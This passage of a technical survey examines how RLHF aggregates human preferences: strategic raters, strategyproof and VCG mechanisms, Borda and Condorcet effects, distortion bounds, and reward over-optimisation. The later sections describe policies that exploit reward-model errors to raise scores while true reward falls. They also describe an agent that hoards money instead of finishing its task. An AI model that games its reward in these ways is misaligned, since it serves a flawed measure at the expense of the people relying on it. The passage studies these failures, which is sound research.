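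Approximation can still strengthen a weak incentive. With the median, a rater who wants 9 gets the same result whether she reports 9 or 7. *Strictly strategy-proof auctions* (2018) shows that, when people know their own values, any rule under which lying never helps can be approximated by one under which lying always hurts.

### How often lying pays

A designer might instead accept a rule that people can manipulate only rarely. To measure how often manipulation is possible, researchers usually assume that each voter's ranking is drawn independently, with all rankings equally likely. They call a rule ε-far from the strategyproof rules if making it strategyproof requires changing the winner for at least a fraction ε of all possible sets of ballots.

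Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, picked a random voter and replaced her ballot with a random one. For three alternatives and n voters, they proved that she benefits with probability at least

C × ε⁶ / n

where C is a very small constant and ε measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship and from having only two possible winners. If the rule treats all the alternatives alike, ε⁶ becomes ε² and the constant is more reasonable.

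For any number of alternatives k from three upwards, Mossel and Rácz prove that the share of sets of ballots in which some voter can gain by lying is at least

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ × n⁶⁷ × k¹⁶⁶)

With 100 voters, three alternatives and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed minimum share is less than 1 in 10²⁶⁷, too small to detect in any election. Mossel and Rácz say that the bound is not tight and that they did not try to optimise it. The bound matters because it shows that, for a fixed ε, opportunities to manipulate can't disappear exponentially fast as voters are added, though the theorem allows them to become very rare.

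Under plurality voting, where the option with the most first-place votes wins, opportunities for manipulation become rarer as the number of voters, n, grows. Friedgut and colleagues note that a single voter can manipulate the result in at most on the order of 1/√n of cases, because one vote matters only when the leading options are nearly tied. With a hundred times as many voters, this limit is ten times lower. Accepting occasional manipulation therefore makes the obstacle much smaller in large groups, but not in a group of three raters.

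These figures depend on the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. Chances to manipulate are rarer when raters mostly agree, because close contests are rarer, and more common when a question splits raters evenly. The figures also exclude groups who lie together, and they measure how often a lie benefits the rater who tells it but not how much harm it does.

A voting rule might also resist manipulation if profitable lies were too hard to find. Finding one is NP-hard for some rules, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel showed that, if a rule treats all alternatives alike and is far from a dictatorship, a random voter who shuffles four neighbouring alternatives on her ballot gains with a probability that shrinks only polynomially as the numbers of voters and alternatives grow. Friedgut and colleagues point out that only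 a few voters may be able to find a useful lie this way.

### Strategyproof RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply these ideas to raters who care about the model that training produces. In their setting, k raters each compare n given pairs of responses. A rater's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Her answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, but she may answer as if she had different weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across raters.

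Suppose response A scores 0.5 for both accuracy and warmth, while response B scores 0.75 for accuracy and 0 for warmth. Ana cares only about accuracy and Ben only about warmth. A gives them a total reward of 1 and B gives them 0.75, so a method that maximises the total picks A, which is worth 0.5 to Ana. If she answers as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes accuracy, A's apparent total falls to 0.5. The method then picks B, which is worth 0.75 to her and nothing to Ben.

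In a more extreme example from the paper, one rater pretends to love a feature that nobody cares about because it accompanies the response she slightly prefers. The method then chooses a response that is nearly worthless to everyone. More data doesn't help, because the method learns her false weights perfectly. The example requires the other raters to have weak preferences. Each one's weights are only 1/(k − 1) of the size that the model allows, so one exaggerated report can outweigh them all.

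Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k raters, every strategyproof method has a worst case in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. They give each response its own feature, so that raters can rank the responses in any order, and then apply Gibbard's 1978 theorem. In the worst case, as in the ten friends' trip, each rater has a different favourite, but all share a second choice that is almost as good.

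To get around this, they assume that a policy can set the level of every feature independently, anywhere within a fixed range. A rater then wants as much as possible of each feature she likes and as little as possible of each one she dislikes, so only the sign of each weight matters. Taking the median weight for each feature is therefore much like a majority vote between "high" and "low", where lying doesn't help because there are only two outcomes.

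In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights from noisy comparisons. The proposed method works out which weights are plausible for each rater, takes medians, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible medians. An estimation error can flip the sign of a median, which leaves a small incentive to lie. Ignoring logarithms, a rater's gain from lying is at most on the order of

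κ × √(d/n)

where κ is larger if her comparisons reveal little about some of the possible policies. Four times as many comparisons per rater halve this limit. Like the tolerance τ for a single respondent, this limit doesn't keep answers close to the truth, so Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a separate bound on the lost reward, which also covers raters who lie whenever lying is at least as good as honesty whatever the others do. If the comparisons cover the best policy well, the loss is at most on the order of

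√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

The second term grows with the number of raters, so a developer with ten times as many raters needs a hundred times as many comparisons from each to keep that term the same. The median weight doesn't approach the average in every population, so adding raters doesn't always shrink the first term as it is supposed to. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2, the average is −0.2 and the median stays at 1 however many raters there are. The method would then maximise a feature that lowers average reward.

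The assumption about features is also strong for language models. If extra detail makes a response both more helpful and more dangerous, a developer can't set helpfulness and danger independently, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Truthful comparisons through payments

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) considers a planner who can pay people but doesn't ask them to put a price on anything. For example, an electricity company needs households to reduce their use at certain times and wants to keep the total discomfort low. Each household compares pairs of possible reductions. The planner estimates each household's discomfort from its answers, then uses the VCG mechanism to decide who cuts back and how much to pay each household.

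Landolt and colleagues assume that costs are a weighted sum of d known features and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known level of noise. If the planner asks K well-chosen questions per household, then with probability at least 1 − δ a household can gain at most on the order of

d × √(log(1/δ)/K)

by answering dishonestly. When the planner alternates between asking questions and allocating reductions over T rounds, the total gain grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the average gain per round approaches zero.

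They tested the method on simulated households with cost parameters between 0.1 and 0.5, using 1,000 questions each. One household answered as if its parameters were higher or lower than they were. The table gives the largest gain in utility across repeated runs, compared with a scheme that simply pays households their estimated costs.

| Change in the household's parameters | Paid its estimated costs | VCG |
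|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

Households gain by exaggerating their costs under the simple scheme, but gain almost nothing by doing so under VCG. However, the households were simulated to match the model's assumptions, and the table covers only four simple lies. VCG would also be harder to use in RLHF, because a household knows how a warmer room feels, whereas a rater would need some idea of what a change in a model's behaviour is worth to her in money. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many real applications.

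### Whether raters lie in practice

The theorems show that raters can have a reason to lie, but they don't show whether raters act on it. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that raters might misreport their preferences, for example to reinforce narratives they favour, and Stanford's chapter also lists strategic answers as a possibility, but neither measures how often this happens. The dishonest households in Landolt and colleagues' work are simulated.

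A rater's motive to lie depends on how much she cares about the model's behavior and how much influence she has over it. Someone paid to compare recipes, whose answers are a tiny part of the data, has little reason to work out a clever lie. An activist who rates answers about her own cause has more reason, particularly if few other people rate the same topic.

Many paid raters may have a stronger motive to save effort than to influence the outcome. Stanford's chapter describes research by Hartline and colleagues on students who grade each other's work and earn credit for accuracy. Under one scoring rule, a student could score 96% for accuracy by giving everyone 80%, without reading any of the work. A strategyproof way of combining answers wouldn't fix this, because such a student doesn't care what grades the others get.

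## What is lost when comparisons from different people are pooled

Even if every rater answers honestly, votes don't show how much people care. Suppose a developer asks raters to choose between replies A and B. 60% prefer A by 1 point, and 40% prefer B by 3. A's average lead is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

so B is better on average. If the 60% prefer A by 3 points and the 40% prefer B by 1, A leads by 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4. The vote is 60–40 for A in both cases, so no way of counting it can show which reply has the higher average.

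The calculation assumes that a point means the same for everyone, which choices alone can't establish. By convention, the Bradley–Terry model places two replies one point apart for a person who picks the better one 73% of the time.

Aiming for the average also has a technical justification. Comparisons determine each person's rewards only up to an added constant. If a developer tried to maximise the reward of the worst-off group, adding a constant to one group's rewards could change which group was worst off without changing anyone's answers. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem. They choose equal weights, but note that this is a social choice as well as a technical one.

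### Why noisy answers don't solve the problem

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a developer could measure the strength of one person's preferences by questioning her many times. This doesn't work with one anonymous answer from each of many people.

For example, everyone in a uniform population might choose A over B 55% of the time, so A leads by 0.20 in log-odds. In a divided population, 60% of people might choose A 90% of the time, and the other 40% only 2.5% of the time. A again gets 55% of the choices, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.55. But the first group prefers A by 2.20 and the second prefers B by 3.66, so B leads by about 0.15 on average.

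Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking of responses by average reward from anonymous comparisons if the chance of choosing a response varies continuously with the difference in reward. The result applies whenever there are at least two responses and two types of people. It holds even under a weak definition of learning, which only requires a method to beat chance by some fixed margin and lets it use more answers when the averages are closer together.

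One of their proofs works by concentrating the same average preference in fewer people. Suppose 1% of people prefer A by 100 points and the rest are indifferent. A leads by 1 point on average and gets about 50.5% of the votes. If instead one person in 10,000 prefers A by 10,000 points, A still leads by 1 point but gets only 50.005%. With the preference concentrated in few enough people, any fixed number of answers looks like coin tosses, whether those people prefer A or B. No method can beat chance in both cases, because it would have to choose A more than half the time and B more than half the time when given the same coin tosses.

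This proof relies on people with extremely strong preferences. But in the 55–45 example, nobody has a preference stronger than 3.7 points, so ruling out extreme preferences would not make the ranking learnable.

### Linking answers from the same person

A developer who knows which answers came from the same person can distinguish the uniform population from the divided one. Someone in the uniform population who answers the question twice, independently, chooses A both times with probability 0.55², or about 30%. In the divided population, the average probability of choosing A both times is 49%.

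Someone asked the same question twice may remember their first answer, so Shirali and colleagues use pairs of different questions answered by the same person. They train a model to predict these pairs of answers, then use it to estimate how a person would answer the same question twice. From this they estimate how much preferences vary between people, and they use that estimate to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO).

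The correction is only approximate, because knowing how much preferences vary doesn't determine their average. In a third population, half the people might choose A about 98% of the time and half about 12%. A would get 55% of single answers and both of two linked answers 49% of the time, just as in the divided population. But A leads by about 0.9 on average in this population, while B leads in the divided one. Linking three answers would distinguish these two populations, but it would not distinguish some others.

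A developer can recover the average exactly by having someone of every type judge each pair and fitting the model only to unanimous answers. Suppose Ana prefers A by 1 and Ben prefers B by 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they give the same answer 29% of the time, and 88% of these shared answers are for B. An 88% preference corresponds to a gap of 2, which is Ben's 3 minus Ana's 1. The fitted model therefore learns the right ranking, but the developer has to discard 71% of the data.

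Methods like DPO fit a policy directly to comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of people, any such method that reliably finds the best policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average the models' scores.

The researchers tested the unanimity method with simulated raters who liked long, short or medium-length text. A standard reward model matched the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous answers matched it on 93.9%. For DPO, using unanimous answers raised the figure from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers got these answers by sampling the simulated raters repeatedly until they agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

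### What standard RLHF learns instead

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell found that standard RLHF ranks responses by a version of the Borda count. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen response from the comparison data.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that the response with the higher reward also has the higher Borda score, assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score. At the best fit, the model's predicted share of wins for each response equals its actual share. A higher reward always means a higher predicted share, and therefore a higher actual share, which is what the Borda score measures.

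Unlike the ranking by average reward, the ranking by Borda score depends on which responses the developer chose to compare. The table shows an example from Shirali and colleagues with two equally large groups of raters.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to half the raters | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to the other half | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

B narrowly beats A in direct comparisons, with 50.2% of the votes. But A beats C 57% of the time, while B beats C only 52% of the time, so showing C more often helps A more than B. When A and B appear equally often, the reward model ranks B first if C makes up 2% of the responses raters see, but ranks A first if C makes up 4%. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't change either result.

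A developer could cause such a change by accident. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of paraphrases may reflect how the developer sampled responses more than what people want. Two extra paraphrases of C could change whether the model learns to prefer A or B.

To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues used answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. They treated the answer options as candidate responses and estimated how much respondents valued each one. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136 of those. The comparisons were simulated, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in AI training.

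The Borda count also favours compromises. Suppose a third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, valuing long, medium and short ones at 4, 1 and 0. Another third have the opposite preference, with values of 0, 1 and 4. The rest slightly prefer medium ones, with values of 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, while medium ones average 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so the reward model ranks them first.

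Some developers may want this, since a compromise is less likely to upset anyone. But a majority's mild preference can also outweigh a minority's strong objection. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of people prefer one response to the alternative by 0.5, while the other 10% find it offensive and prefer the alternative by 10.5. The offensive response wins 56% of comparisons, although it is worse by 0.6 on average.

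### Condorcet cycles

A group's majority preferences may not fit any reward function, even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three replies A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle, which no reward function can match because A would have to score higher than itself.

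When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, their preferences form a cycle. No reward function can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to score A above itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when there are no ties, some reward function agrees with every majority if and only if there is no cycle.

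Liu and colleagues also calculate how likely cycles are. With three responses, people can have six different rankings, and about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among them produce a cycle. With n responses and at least three raters who each draw a ranking at random, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂ × n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. A similar result holds if some responses tend to rank higher than others, as long as these differences are limited.

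This suggests that a reward model will almost certainly get some majority preference wrong if a prompt has enough possible responses. How much this matters is less clear. The result requires only one cycle, which may involve only responses that the model would rarely give. One response can also beat all the others even if the rest form a cycle. Random rankings also poorly describe how raters judge answers to a factual question, since nearly all raters will prefer the correct ones.

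Liu and colleagues show that as the number of responses grows, it becomes less likely that any one response beats every other by a majority. With three raters and n responses, the probability falls roughly like 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses make such a winner about ten times less likely. This result assumes that the rankings are random.

### Arrow's theorem and what a reward model can distinguish

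Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, is a more general result about combining rankings. It covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a single group ranking. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
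- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

The Borda count fails the second condition, since the number of comparisons with C can determine whether A ranks above B. Ranking by average reward meets all three conditions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because average reward uses information about how strongly people prefer one option to another, which rankings don't contain.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) applies this work to how reward models represent responses. A reward model turns each response into a list of features and computes a score from them, so it must give the same score to responses with the same features. Dong and colleagues divide the model's error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and falls as the features become more detailed. The other comes from group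 preferences that no reward function can fit, and can rise because more detailed features reveal more cycles in those preferences.

In the three-way cycle, a model that can't distinguish A from C has to predict a 50–50 split between them, although two thirds of people prefer C. A model that can distinguish all three still can't fit the cycle. The best fit gives them equal rewards, so this model also predicts 50–50 for every pair. Both models make the same predictions, but the first does so because its simpler features hide the disagreement without resolving it.

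In experiments with simulated data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total error with an intermediate number of features. The cycles alone can't explain why error rose with more features. Extra features can go unused, so with unlimited data and perfect fitting, adding them would never raise the total error. The increase more likely comes from limits on the data or the fitting.

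### How much average reward is lost

An approximate method might still choose a response that is nearly as good as the best. To measure this, researchers use distortion, an idea from voting theory:

distortion = best achievable average reward / average reward of the chosen policy, in the worst case

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means a method might achieve only half of the best possible average. Regret is the difference between the two averages rather than their ratio.

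Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate distortion when each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same reliability β. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

even with unlimited people. If people make several comparisons each, the same limit applies to RLHF and to many other methods.

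The proof uses a population in which every comparison splits evenly overall. For example, let β be 5, and suppose about 44% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 56% value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.4. The special response is worth 0.44 on average, and each of the others only about 0.23. But every pair splits almost exactly 50–50, because under the formula a gap of 1 shifts the vote by less than two and a half times as much as a gap of 0.4. With many responses to choose from, a method can only guess which one is special, and will usually be wrong. Distortion is highest when the minority is tiny, but the loss in average reward is then also tiny, so high distortion doesn't always mean large regret.

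Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, achieves the best possible guarantee. The developer trains a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, rather than to score each response, and then looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other allowed policy. In the three-way cycle, this policy gives each reply a third of the time. The policy must win at least half the time even against the one with the highest average reward, and Gölz and colleagues show that a policy can't do this if its own average reward is too low.

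The table shows what the methods guarantee when nothing limits how far the model can move from its starting point. The RLHF figures are upper bounds, so the true distortion may be lower.

| β | How often people pick the better option when the gap is 1 | Nash learning | RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | at most 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | at most 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | at most 25.0 |

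Accepting an approximate answer therefore helps a lot when choices are noisy. At β = 1, Nash learning guarantees 92% of the best average, although no method can learn the exact ranking. The guarantee falls as people become more reliable, to only 20% at β = 10, because their answers then reveal less about how strongly they prefer one option to another.

With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, now measured against the best policy within the same distance of that model. RLHF can do much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially with β.

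Gölz and colleagues show this with an example of three replies. In a version with β = 10, most people value A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while one person in 2,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, which almost always beats both A and B. B wins slightly more often than A because a few people strongly prefer it, so the reward model scores it higher. This would be harmless if the model could switch to C, but if the starting model almost never produces C, the limit on drift leaves only A and B. RLHF then selects B, which is worth 0.0005 on average, although A is worth about 200 times as much.

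The distortion can grow exponentially because the comparisons focus on a response that the model can't easily produce. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether this can still happen if developers draw the compared responses from the starting model. If developers choose the two responses in a pair together instead of independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded, even for a fixed β.

DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning doesn't recover how strongly people hold their preferences either. If 60% of people vote for A and 40% for B, and nothing limits drift from the starting model, Nash learning always chooses A, regardless of which group cares more.

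### The same problem with a single rater

The strength of people's preferences can be lost even when everyone agrees. Suppose a model can either answer directly or check its work and correct mistakes, and it has to use one strategy for all problems because it can't tell in advance which ones need checking. On 60% of problems, checking is unnecessary, and every rater prefers the direct answer by 1 point. On the other 40%, checking prevents an error, and raters prefer the careful answer by 3 points. The direct strategy wins 60% of comparisons, but the careful one is better on average.

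*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this result. No method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always choose the best available model, because comparisons don't show how to weigh gains on one prompt against losses on another.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that comparisons may not be enough to find even a nearly optimal model. They treat training as teaching a model which of its m existing strategies to use for each prompt, and they assume that prompts far outnumber both the strategies and the kinds of prompt the model can distinguish. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons of every pair of strategies on every prompt, every method has a worst-case distortion at least on the order of √m, so quadrupling the number of strategies doubles this bound.

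The results of Gölz and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues differ because they make different assumptions:

| | Gölz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the conflict | People disagree about a single prompt | The best strategy varies between prompts |
| Answers | Noisy, following the Bradley–Terry model | Free of errors |
| Best possible distortion | About β/2 for large β, however many responses there are | At least on the order of √m for m strategies |

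Noise in people's choices helps only if it reveals the size of the gap between the values they assign to the options. Zhao and colleagues also consider a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its value. Someone who values two replies at 0.2 and 0.1 then chooses the better one two thirds of the time, and so does someone who values them at 0.02 and 0.01. The noise reveals only the ratio of the values, not the difference between them, and the worst-case distortion is at least on the order of m.

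To test whether comparisons discourage careful reasoning in practice, Zhao and colleagues generated two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one that rechecked its own steps and one that didn't. The language model Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the rater, chose the more direct answer in a large majority of cases. This fits the theory, but human raters might judge differently. The test also left out cases where checking prevents a wrong answer, so it doesn't show that the direct strategy would win overall.

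A few numerical ratings could remove much of the distortion. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that on the order of (log m)² ratings, combined with rankings, are enough to keep distortion below a fixed limit however large m is. But the ratings have to reflect how much people value each response. If one rater gives 9 to anything she likes and another rarely goes above 7, averaging their ratings gives more influence to whoever uses more of the scale.

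## How a small error in the learned reward becomes a large loss

A reward model can be slightly wrong because the developer collected too few comparisons, misjudged how raters make mistakes, or pooled raters who disagree. The damage depends on how the developer uses the model. A rare mistake does little harm if the developer only wants to predict the next comparison. But training a policy to score well is a search for the responses with the highest scores, and these tend to include the ones the model overrates most.

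### When every score is nearly right

Suppose the model's score for every response is within ε of the true reward, and the developer picks the response with the highest score. Then

true reward of the chosen response ≥ its score − ε ≥ score of the best response − ε ≥ true reward of the best response − 2ε

The regret is therefore at most 2ε. If no score is off by more than 0.1, the developer loses at most 0.2. This limit can't be improved, because a response worth 0 and a response worth 0.2 could both score 0.1, and the developer might pick the one worth 0.

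The same limit applies to policies that choose at random among several responses. As *PoEM* (2026) points out, changing every reward by at most ε changes the value of any policy by at most ε. A penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't change the argument, because the penalty is the same whichever reward the developer uses. But for an agent that takes many steps, the errors can add up. If the reward is off by 0.1 at each of 50 steps, the total can be off by 5, and the regret can reach 10.

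### When scores are right only on average

Developers can't check the score of every possible response. They test the model on a sample, which tells them about its average error.

Suppose the starting model gives one kind of bad response 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores it at 5, although its true reward is −5, and scores everything else correctly. The average error is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. If the developer tests the reward model on random pairs of responses, only about 0.2% of the pairs include the bad one, so the reward model ranks at least 99.8% of them correctly. But if the best of the other responses has a reward of 1, a policy that maximises the score will always give the bad response. Its true reward is then −5 instead of 1, a regret of 6, which is 600 times the average error.

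*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the training data give some probability to everything the agent could do, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed average error above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward model with no more than that error still leads to a policy with high regret. This can happen when a bad policy mostly does things that are rare in the data, because the model can badly overrate those things without raising its average error much.

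Guaranteeing a low regret requires a very small average error in the learned reward. If every response makes up at least a share p of the data, an average error of e means that the error on any one response is at most e/p, and the regret is at most 2e/p. With p = 0.001, the developer needs an average error below 0.00005 to guarantee a regret below 0.1. For language models, p is far smaller. A 100-word reply in which each word had a 50% chance of coming next has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰.

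*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) separates two influences on regret. One is the reward model's error on the responses the developer has labelled. The other is a coverage factor, which measures how well those responses represent the policies that training might produce. If rewards are bounded, so is the error, but the coverage factor can still be arbitrarily large. The paper therefore proposes choosing which responses to label so that this factor stays small.

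### What a penalty for drift changes

In RLHF, developers limit drift partly to keep the policy near responses that the reward model has seen. They usually measure drift by the KL divergence of the new policy from the starting model. If λ is the weight on this penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(score / λ)

Suppose that, besides the bad response, the starting model gives a response worth 1 in 49.9% of cases and one worth 0 in 50%. The table shows what happens as the developer weakens the penalty.

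| Weight on the penalty, λ | Chance of the bad response | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 7.4% | 1.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 4.34 | −4.06 |

A policy that always gave the good response would earn 1, but a penalty strong enough to keep the bad response rare also prevents most of the possible improvement. With a weak penalty, training does more harm than good. The developer sees only the scores, which keep rising, and so can't tell from them when to stop.

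Limiting drift from the starting model makes the guarantee easier to meet. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) notes that the data then need to cover only policies within a certain distance of that model, not every possible policy. But some of those policies may still give bad responses that were very rare in the data. Fluri and colleagues prove that regret can be high despite low average error, even with the kind of penalty that RLHF uses.

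### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the effect of the penalty depends on how common very large errors are. In their model, a response's score is its true reward plus an error. The errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy could behave like the starting model 99% of the time and otherwise give responses with errors above 1,000. This adds at least about 10 to its average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 from the starting model. If it instead gives responses with errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 times, its average score still rises by at least about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.002. Making the errors larger and these responses rarer can raise the average score to any level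 with almost no KL divergence. The policy is hardly more useful than the starting model because it behaves the same way almost all the time.

This trick fails when errors are light-tailed. If the chance of an error above t is exp(−t), both versions require a KL divergence of about 10, because responses with such large errors are so improbable to begin with. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit.

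Independence is a strong condition. In a variation on one of their examples, the reward model makes errors only on mediocre responses, whose true rewards lie between −1 and 1. These errors follow a wider bell curve than the true rewards do. The highest scores then belong almost entirely to overrated mediocre responses, so selecting for high scores never gets the true reward above about 1, even though excellent responses exist.

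To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 language-model responses looked roughly like a bell curve, which suggests light tails. A search for inputs with unusually high scores found none high enough to justify the drift. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.03 while adding about 13 to the KL divergence. But this search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and light-tailed scores don't prove that errors are independent of quality.

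A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but the cap may itself be an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss. The agent then has no reason to prefer a loss at that limit to a far larger one.

### Rewards that leave something out

A reward can score some responses wrongly, as in the cases so far, but it can also measure everything it includes exactly and still omit something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the example of a service that recommends videos or posts. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four quantities. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four quantities can't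 add up to more than 100.

Suppose the service starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being. An algorithm then maximises revenue plus engagement, which are the easiest to measure.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | What the algorithm measures | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
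| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The algorithm helps at first because the service had neglected revenue and engagement. After the total reaches 20, further optimisation makes things worse. The last step gains 0.14 on the measured qualities and loses 2 on the others.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually brings total value below any given level, if at least one omitted quality can fall far enough. The main condition is roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each quality adds less value, relative to the resources it uses, the more of it there is, and certain technical conditions are met. The result applies to every way of optimising the objective, including those that do as little harm as possible.

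One remedy is to prevent the algorithm from changing anything that its objective omits, though this is difficult when nobody has a complete list of what was omitted. Another is to revise the objective regularly, so that it always covers the qualities where an improvement currently adds the most value for the resources it uses. In the example, the designer would start with revenue and engagement and stop the algorithm when all four qualities reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions lead to steady improvement if the algorithm wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

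A learned reward can also include something that people value only as a means. A rater who compares two unfinished tasks may prefer the one with more money left, because the money will be useful later. A program that treats money as a goal may hoard it instead of finishing the task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows, in a simple example, that even slightly confusing means with ends can cause severe misalignment.

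### Measuring over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true reward changes as developers optimise a policy harder against a learned reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs, then optimised a policy against each one while tracking the policy's score from the gold model.

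They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The other method was reinforcement learning. Let D be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, measured from its starting point, followed these curves:

best-of-n: D × (a − bD)

reinforcement learning: D × (a − b log D)

Here a measures how quickly the score improves at first, and b measures how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The values of a and b differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at D = a/(2b) and then falls. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

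Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance from its starting point. Adding a KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier, without improving the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

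They also show that random noise can't fully explain the fall. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, the expected true reward rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the score:

variance of the true reward / (variance of the true reward + variance of the noise)

With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real. The developer gains less than expected, but the true reward never falls. It can fall only if the noise is of a different kind or the errors are related to quality. Kwa and colleagues think errors related to quality are the more likely explanation, because the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails.

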